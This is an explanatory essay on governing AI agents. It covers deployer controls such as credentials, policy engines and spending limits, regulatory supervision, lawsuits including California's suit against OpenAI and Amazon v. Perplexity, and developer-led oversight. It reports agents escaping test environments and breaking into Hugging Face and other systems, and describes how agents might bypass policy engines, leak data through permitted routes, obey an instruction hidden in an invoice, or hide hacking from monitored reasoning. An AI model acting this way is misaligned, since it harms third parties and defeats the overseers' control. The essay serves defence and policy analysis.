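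Next, the organisation gives the agent its own identity. If the agent used the finance manager's login, nobody could tell its payments from hers, and it could access everything she can. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes agents that do a job for the business from agents that do a task for one person. The payments agent does a job for the business, so it acts under its own name alone. An agent that helps one engineer should act under both its own identity and the engineer's, so that the log shows both names, and should do only what both have permission to do.

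The agent also needs credentials, digital keys that identify it to the payment system. Thakker would never give an agent a long-lived credential. Suppose each one lasts 15 minutes and works only for creating payments. A thief then has at most 15 minutes to use a stolen copy, and cannot read contracts with it. It is safer still for a separate program (a proxy) to attach the credential to each request, so that the agent never holds it. However, a token that can renew itself is effectively long-lived, and a proxy that attaches credentials to any request will also do so for a hijacked agent.

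These steps establish who is asking. The policy engine decides whether the answer is yes. It sits between the agent and the payment system, and checks every payment at the moment the agent proposes it. The timing matters because, as the joint guidance warns, a system that checks permissions only at start-up may go on acting on an approval that is out of date. The wholesaler's engine applies four rules:

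- The payee must be on the list of approved suppliers.
- The agent may pay each supplier up to $1,000 a day by itself.
- Anything above that goes to a person.
- The agent's unapproved payments may not exceed $20,000 a day in total.

One morning might go like this:

| Time | Proposed payment | Supplier's total for the day, if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.05 | $600 to a paper supplier | $600 | Allow |
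| 9.40 | $300 to the same supplier | $900 | Allow |
| 10.15 | $300 to the same supplier | $1,200 | Ask a person |
| 11.00 | $250 to an unknown company | $250 | Block |

A simpler limit of $1,000 per payment would have let the 10.15 payment through, and would have let an attacker split a $10,000 payment into ten of $1,000. With 200 approved suppliers, the limit per supplier alone would allow up to $200,000 a day without a person's approval. The fourth rule, the daily total, cuts that to $20,000, so if nobody notices a fault for three days, the agent can misdirect at most $60,000 by itself. The company can work out this figure without knowing how the model works or why it failed, which is a large part of the appeal of controlling agents from outside.

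People can carefully review only a limited number of an agent's actions. If a careful check takes ten minutes, checking all 60 invoices would take ten hours a day, and the reviewer would soon start clicking "approve" without reading. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST's August post compares this with the fatigue people feel when their phones keep asking them to confirm a login. The post describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan. The joint guidance adds that the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

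The department can also limit where the agent connects. The payments agent needs to reach only the bank and the invoice system, so the network can block all other connections. This matters most when the other controls fail, because an agent that has picked up secret data still has to send it somewhere to leak it. Data can leak even through a destination the company permits, for example if the agent hides it in the web address it requests.

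If something goes wrong, the department revokes access by removing the agent from the registry and issuing it no more credentials. The last credential expires within 15 minutes, even if the department cannot cancel it. Organisations may be slower than this in practice, and revocation does not recover money the agent has already paid. The wholesaler would have to ask the supplier to return it, which is one more reason to pay only suppliers it knows.

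### Why permission for each step is not enough

The rule on the paper supplier had to take earlier payments into account, because whether the third was acceptable depended on the first two. Some of the worst things an agent can do also consist of steps that are acceptable separately but not together. An agent that prepares reports may have good reason to read confidential financial data and to email people outside the company. If it reads the data and then sends such an email, it may be leaking the data.

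Ordinary access control checks each action separately, so it cannot detect a leak in which an agent reads confidential data from a database and later emails it, if the agent is allowed to do both. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a rule against such leaks has to apply to the agent's path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Instructing the agent not to leak data makes a leak less likely but does not block the email if the agent tries to send it. A filter that scans the email for card numbers would miss a paragraph that paraphrases confidential merger plans.

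They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function takes the agent's identity (A), its path so far (P), the action it now proposes (s*), and a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done (Σ), and returns the probability that the action would break the policy. Access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1.

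Their rule against leaks gives each piece of data a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the engine divides the highest level the agent has touched by the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, an agent that has read a level 4 file scores 0.8, and its email might have to wait for a person to approve it. If the agent has read only public price lists at level 0, it scores 0 and the same email goes out. The engine can store the highest level so far and update it after every step, so it does not have to search the whole path each time.

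A simpler solution is to give no agent both permissions. The joint guidance recommends separate agents for separate functions, so one agent could read the data and another could send the emails. This works as long as the first agent doesn't pass the secret to the second. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory staff and its traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each stays within its permissions, and only the shared record Σ shows that the information has passed from the advisory side to the trading side.

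Path rules have costs too. An agent that opens one confidential file early in a long task scores high on every later email, including harmless ones. Combining policies makes this worse. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action breaks at least one policy as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.1, v is about 0.65, and the engine may block an action even though each policy scored it low. The paper acknowledges this problem. The formula also treats the policies as independent. If several of them respond to the same thing, such as a confidential file, the formula counts it several times and overstates the risk.

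Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Two of the three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that sells a policy engine, and they say its scores currently indicate severity, not measured probabilities. But the point about sequences does not depend on the scores. A yes-or-no rule requiring approval for any external email after a confidential read would catch the leak, and an auditor could verify it.

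More seriously, the agent may get around the engine. An agent that can write and run code might contact the email server directly, so the engine works only if the surrounding system leaves no other route. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents do not plan around such controls, though they called the assumption fragile. That assumption has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and NIST assumed in its October advice that agents will often find the gaps.

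### How supervisors make the controls compulsory

A company has less reason to guard its customers' secrets than its own money. In some industries, a regulator can use its existing powers to correct for this.

FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warned in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that long chains of reasoning can make their decisions hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, where to require a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their behaviour.

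These suggestions create no new legal duties, but FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to comply with securities law and FINRA's own rules. If a firm's agent sent client data to an outsider, the firm would have to explain why its system was reasonable, which would be difficult if it had ignored risks that FINRA had described in print. The rule covers AI agents without mentioning them, so FINRA can describe new risks every year without waiting for Congress.

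Voluntary guidance can become a requirement in a similar way elsewhere. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, tells companies to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records showing how they reduced the risks. But this depends on having a supervisor, and the wholesaler has no equivalent of FINRA, which examines brokers.

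### Contracts and certificates

Many deployers buy their agents, so some of the controls depend on the supplier. The joint guidance addresses its advice on building identity into agents mainly to developers, and suggests that vendors and operators refer to it when they choose a product. The choice matters because a buyer can prevent a bad action if the supplier lets the buyer's policy engine intercept each tool call, but can only find out afterwards if the supplier provides nothing but logs, as Kaptein and colleagues say some third-party services do.

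A contract can require a separate identity for each agent, a point at which the buyer can intercept actions, access to logs, and prompt notice of incidents. It can also require the supplier to impose the same terms on its own suppliers. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small wholesaler usually has to accept the standard contract or go elsewhere.

Certification helps small buyers because every customer can rely on one auditor's work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and relations with suppliers. An auditor who certifies a company under it confirms that the company has a working management process, but a company with such a process can still produce an agent that leaks data.

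AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Certification involves technical tests of the agent and a review of the supplier's policies. The company also works on insurance for agents. If its certificates influence who gets cover and at what price, whoever insures a certified agent loses money when it fails, which should encourage strict testing. But a standard-setter also gains when more suppliers adopt its standard, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It is hard to say which incentive will be stronger until there are enough insurance claims to compare certified agents with others.

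Neither certificate can show whether the wholesaler has set its own limits sensibly. An agent may pass every test at the supplier and still run with access to the customer's whole finance system.

### What IBM's 92 per cent shows

IBM reported in 2026 that 92 per cent of organisations that had suffered an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Such figures don't by themselves show that access controls prevent breaches, though people often cite them as evidence of this. If most organisations lack these controls, most organisations with breaches will lack them too, even if the controls do nothing.

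The missing number is the share of all comparable organisations that lack the controls. Call it q. An organisation without controls is then R times as likely to suffer a breach as one with them, where

R = (0.92 / q) ÷ (0.08 / (1 − q)) = 11.5 × (1 − q) / q

| Share of all organisations without proper controls (q) | How many times likelier a breach is without them (R) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 |
| 75% | 3.8 |
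| 90% | 1.3 |
| 92% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.6 |

If half of all organisations lack the controls, IBM's finding suggests a strong connection between lacking them and being breached. If 92 per cent lack them, it shows no connection, and if 95 per cent do, organisations with the controls are breached more often than those without. IBM's 92 per cent figure is compatible with every row of the table.

Even if q were known, R could still be misleading. Organisations with poor access controls probably have other weaknesses, such as unpatched software, which would make R too large. A company that has just had a breach is also more likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper". But organisations that monitor their agents closely will discover breaches that careless ones never notice, which makes R too small. A better study would follow similar organisations over time and record their controls before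 any breach.

There are good reasons, apart from the survey, to think access controls work. An agent that has no credential for the payment system cannot pay anyone through it unless it steals one or finds another route. But the survey suggests that many companies have not taken even this basic step, which weakens the case for leaving control to deployers. Security departments could impose such controls, but whether they do depends on their budgets and on how much of the harm their companies would bear.

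### Restricting an agent without retraining it

Critics object that a deployer can restrict an agent but cannot retrain it. The joint guidance reflects this division by recommending measures such as adversarial training (training an agent on hostile examples) mainly to developers and vendors. A deployer can still change the agent's instructions, return to an earlier version or switch to another supplier.

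The lack of retraining matters less when the policy engine can distinguish faulty actions from correct ones. Suppose the payments agent sometimes pays the same invoice twice. The engine can compare invoice numbers and block the second payment, which for the wholesaler is about as good as retraining and much faster. Now suppose the agent is too easily persuaded that an inflated invoice is fair. The engine lets that payment through because it has a known supplier, a new invoice number and an amount within the limit. The spending limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent the agent from making the same mistake the next day. Thakker similarly points out that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy stops hijacked agents from misusing access they legitimately have.

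Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions may also push an agent towards paths nobody anticipated. An agent that cannot email a report might put it in a shared folder that outsiders can open. The deployer can block that route as well, but the underlying problem remains, and each new rule prevents some useful work.

The objection is therefore strongest for agents that exercise judgement, such as those that assess loans or advise patients, because their errors look much like their successes. For agents that move money, change files or send messages, outside limits can prevent much harm whatever the model's tendencies. These limits give less protection to people outside the company using the agent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the developer and the organisation running the agents, so no customer's security department could restrain them. Hugging Face could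 defend its own systems, but it had no control over the permissions OpenAI had given its agents.

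## The case for courts and general law

Hugging Face had no control over the permissions of the agents that attacked it, but a company in its position can sue whoever ran those agents. A state attorney general can also sue on the public's behalf. Neither needs a new AI law, because businesses already have duties not to mislead people, to take reasonable care and to stay out of other people's computers.

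The best argument for relying on these duties is that a judge can look at what went wrong and ask whether the company behaved reasonably. A legislature that wants to regulate how laboratories test agents must guess what will go wrong and describe it in advance. Few legislators could have foreseen that hundreds of agents in a test would break into another company together, but negligence law covers careless testing of any kind. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, stated the principle in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

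General law also lets the company choose the method, so there is no technical rulebook to keep up to date. When Bonta pressed OpenAI in 2025 to make ChatGPT safer for children, he said he was interested in the outcome and added, "We leave it to them for the how", according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

| Area of law | Who usually sues | What they must show |
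|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, sometimes consumers | The business acted unfairly or misled people |
| Public nuisance | Public authorities | The defendant unreasonably interferes with something the public shares, such as its safety |
| Negligence | Anyone harmed | The defendant did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Product liability | People whom a product has harmed | A defect in the product caused the harm |
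| Computer misuse | Prosecutors, owners of computers | Somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission |

Claimants can combine the laws in the table. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive whose ten counts included negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. But some of these laws adapt to agents better than others. Broad standards such as "unfair" and "reasonable care" apply to new technology more easily than a statute with a precise list of elements, as two American cases from 2026 illustrate.

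### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No court has ruled on the allegations, which the state makes "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has yet to prove them.

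The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* chiefly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but, the state alleges, deliberately removes or omits them during experiments. It had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. But in the weeks before the July attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

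California also alleges many other incidents, including intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information, as well as an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI allegedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are losses of control that the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

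California makes two legal claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, so the state can use the statute to enforce duties set elsewhere. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the business did not intend to. California can therefore compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did, without proving how a laboratory ought to test. This makes the deception claim relatively easy to judge, but a company can protect itself from such claims by promising less.

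The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that unsafe model testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. Typical nuisances used to be blocked roads and polluted rivers, and American courts disagree about what else counts. A California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker in 2021. The case against OpenAI is easier for the state in that OpenAI ran the agents itself, whereas the paint and opioid companies sold products that others used. But much of the harm the state describes is a risk of future attacks, which makes the claim harder to win.

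California wants civil penalties for each violation, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the misconduct. It also wants an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI stop breaking the law and test its models safely. The injunction matters most for correcting OpenAI's conduct, but it would be hard to write without detailed technical rules. A judge doesn't need to write a testing standard to find that a company tested carelessly, but an order to "test safely" gives the company little idea what to do. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order the Federal Trade Commission had made against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable data security without specifying what that involved. If California wins, someone will probably have to write detailed rules for OpenAI's testing, and those rules will bind only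 OpenAI.

### The subpoena and OpenAI's reply

Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. California says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a great deal and still withhold the documents an investigator most wants.

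Pusateri also complained that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic too, and a common failing can still be unlawful. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most tugs had none, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI's point would be stronger if it could show that no laboratory knew how to prevent such escapes, though a judge might then ask why OpenAI ran the tests.

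### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers the whole supply chain, so neither the laboratory that trained a refund agent's model nor the bank that uses the agent can defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

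Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault, so companies are not liable for everything their agents do. Suppose a bank's agent sends a customer's refund to a stranger. The bank cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that it tested the agent properly and that the error was unforeseeable. In a negligence claim, the customer still has to prove that the bank was careless.

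Autonomy and foreseeability may be hard to separate, because the more freely an agent acts, the more easily its developer can say that nobody could have predicted what it did. A sensible court would ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of actions. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a cyberattack was an unforeseeable result of testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

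### Amazon v. Perplexity

Computer-misuse law has adapted less well. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon.com, and sued in November 2025 when Perplexity did not. The companies disagreed mainly about the user-agent string, a label software can use to identify itself to a website. A string that revealed the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one.

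Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. It had reason to expect success because of a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given the company permission. A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order before trial) in March 2026.

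The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, overturned it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained for the court that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant is a tool. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably had not.

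The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act, which is mainly a criminal statute, could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on these facts and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

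For now, a website owner in those nine states cannot count on anti-hacking law to keep out an agent that works through a customer's own browser and account. The owner can still forbid agents in the terms of service, sue for breach of contract and use software to detect and block them. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) recommends that retailers do all of this and record every attempt to get round a block. None of these measures is a complete substitute for anti-hacking law. Terms of service bind the customer, and few shops want to sue their customers. Blocking is difficult if the agent looks like an ordinary browser.

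The result might be different for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the website directly. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what the provider does. He warns that a provider could become legally responsible by crossing a line that nobody has defined. Two agents that do the same thing to a website could then have different legal consequences because of where the software runs, which seems a poor basis for deciding which agents may access it.

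The ruling also exposes a gap in the law when agents exceed their instructions. In Amazon's case, a shopper had told the Assistant to shop, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If an agent is a tool and the statute requires intentional access, a claimant has to find a person or company that intended the access, and OpenAI would say it did not. AB 316 does not supply that intent. The law written specifically for hacking may therefore be the hardest to use when an agent hacks on its own initiative, while negligence does not require intent.

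### Product liability in Europe

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The claimant must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. These provisions put the burden of explaining the system on the manufacturer, which understands it best.

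Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used only for business. A family may have a claim if a defective agent deletes its photographs, but not if the agent pays its savings to the wrong person, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot claim under the directive and must use national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, but dropped it in 2025.

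### Federal and state enforcers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive commercial practices without a law specific to AI. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An inquiry does not mean that any of them broke the law, but the FTC can demand documents from several laboratories and compare them. The comparison should help show what precautions are reasonable and whether OpenAI is right that the problem is common to all the laboratories.

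State enforcers are also working together. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that has demanded transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January, has a new enforcement unit, the ASSET Unit. Specialist units are useful because most prosecutors have never read an AI agent's log, and staff who handle several cases involving AI agents learn which records to ask for.

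### What agency law assumes

The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as employees, brokers and estate agents. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses this law, and the economic theory behind it, to analyse AI agents. He finds that it describes the problems they pose well. Like a human agent, an AI agent may have information its principal (the person it acts for) lacks, has discretion over how to do the job and may not serve the principal's interests faithfully.

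The usual solutions work much less well for AI agents. A principal can offer a broker a commission, check the broker's work, and dismiss or sue one who cheats. Kolt argues that these incentives, monitoring and sanctions may not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at great speed and scale. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose. A human reviewer cannot keep up with a busy agent and may not understand the reasons for the decisions she does check.

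The case for courts still holds, because a court would fine OpenAI, not its agents, and OpenAI responds to money. Kolt himself wants liability to be part of the solution, alongside new technical and legal infrastructure that makes agents more visible. But his argument weakens an assumption that courts usually make. When a court makes an employer pay for a driver's crash, it can assume that the employer has ways to make drivers more careful. A company that pays for its agent's mistakes may not know how to make the agent behave better. The company can still restrict the agent's access or stop using it, so liability will probably change how companies deploy agents more reliably than it changes the agents.

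### Proof and causation

Liability can prevent harm if companies expect to pay. In the earlier example, monitoring that cost $60,000 a year would have prevented $150,000 of expected harm, but the company did not buy it because four-fifths of the harm fell on strangers. Suppose courts make the company pay a share d of the strangers' losses, whether or not it was careful. Its share of the total harm is then

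s = 0.2 + 0.8d

The company buys the monitoring once s exceeds 0.4, which happens when d exceeds 25 per cent. Under negligence law, a d of about 19 per cent would be enough, because a company that monitors properly would owe the strangers nothing. Courts can therefore miss most cases and still change the company's decision. However, the threshold is higher when precautions cost more, and d could easily be very low, because a victim may not know that an agent was responsible, may not be able to find out whose it was, or may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

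Evidence is also hard to get, because the defendant usually holds the records of what an agent did. If California is right about the subpoenas, even a large state with legal powers to demand these records can struggle to get them. City & State PA (2026) reports that the attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI after the July attack asked it to preserve records on the model involved and on how OpenAI discovered the incident. A private claimant can demand documents once a lawsuit is under way, but must know enough to start one. California's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, which is legitimate but gives other laboratories a reason to publish less.

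Causation is hardest to prove in private claims for damages. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in an invoice, and a wholesaler's AI agent obeys it and sends a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. The supplier could blame the wholesaler for letting the agent send emails, the firm that built the agent, or the developer whose model followed the instruction. The supplier has to show that proper care by the defendant would have prevented the loss, and each defendant can blame the others. Repeating the task may not settle the matter, because the same model can respond differently the second time. Attorneys general have an advantage because they can ask a court to stop an unfair practice without proving how much any particular victim lost.

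### Acting after the harm

Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and often long after. Local authorities in California first sued the lead paint makers in 2000, and the case settled in 2019. Amazon's case moved faster, but Amazon still waited four months for a preliminary injunction, which never took effect because higher judges suspended it during the appeal. By the time the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider, ten months had passed, long enough for a developer to release several models, and the courts had decided only what should happen before trial.

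A judge can act earlier if the danger is clear enough. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a claimant normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. State courts apply similar tests. These tests protect companies from orders based on speculation, but they are difficult to meet for a kind of accident that has never happened. Florida can point to the Hugging Face attack, but an attorney general trying to prevent the first such attack would have had to persuade a judge with predictions,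 using evidence that was mostly inside OpenAI.

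## The case for leaving control mainly to developers

OpenAI had most of the evidence about its models and employed the people who could retrain them. Some people conclude from this that developers should stay in charge of making their models safe, while outsiders check the work but do not direct it. The Trump administration also wants to leave control with developers, but mainly because it fears that binding rules would slow American companies and help China.

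### What only the developer can do

Suppose a model tends to break into computers it should leave alone. Its developer can look for the tendency during training, study the model's inner workings, retrain it and withdraw it from every customer at once. Security departments and regulators cannot remove the tendency themselves.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

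An outsider who directed this work could easily make things worse. A regulator might order developers to penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions hacking. The model might then learn to keep hacking without mentioning it in its reasoning, which would make the fault harder to find. A regulator that only checks the results avoids this mistake.

The argument overstates what developers can do, though. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei concedes that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models. A developer also cannot withdraw a model everywhere if it has let people download copies.

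Amodei himself wants developers to be supervised. The Decoder reports that in June he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks. The technical argument is a good reason to let developers choose how to make a model safe, but not to let them decide whether it is safe enough.

### Innovation and China

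In his foreword to the White House's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), Donald Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. On his first day back in office, he had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which placed requirements on developers (PPC Land, 2026). According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

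Supporters of developer control argue that complying with rules takes staff and time away from building better models, while Chinese developers, who don't have to follow American rules, catch up. If the leading country gains a large military and economic advantage, losing the lead could do more harm than the rules prevent. Rules could also hurt small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply many of their provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden.

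A rule's effect on the American lead over China depends heavily on how much it slows developers. If American developers are L months ahead and a rule slows them by a fraction f while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead disappears after L ÷ f months. An eight-month lead would last more than 13 years under a rule that slows progress by 5 per cent, but only 40 months under one that slows it by 20 per cent. A single one-month delay would shorten the lead by one month. These figures are invented, and they assume that Chinese developers learn nothing from American models. If they do, slower American progress would slow China too.

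Amodei shares some of the administration's worry. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, he also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Thezvi thinks the American lead is even larger than Amodei does. The political argument is therefore stronger against rules that slow developers severely than against rules in general.

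### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Amodei. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign.

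The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, under which each company will:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
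3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The third commitment brings in an outside auditor, but the company decides what its controls are meant to do. A developer that plans to review one in a hundred of its agents' logs could pass the audit by doing so, even if it misses most break-ins that way. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the four commitments do not include publishing the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

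The accord has no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding" and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. A company that ignores the accord faces no fine. But if it falsely claims to follow the accord, an attorney general might sue it for deception, as California has sued OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September, Amodei had proposed a more demanding outside check. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as a concession that long reports can still be incomplete.

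*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's, whether or not other companies do the same. The evaluators would check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Infobae adds that they would have desks, badges and company computers, could talk directly to staff, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them.

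Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. But Anthropic and OpenAI still had to agree on terms with the evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

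By 15 October, Anthropic had reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees working with company hardware and office space, and with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

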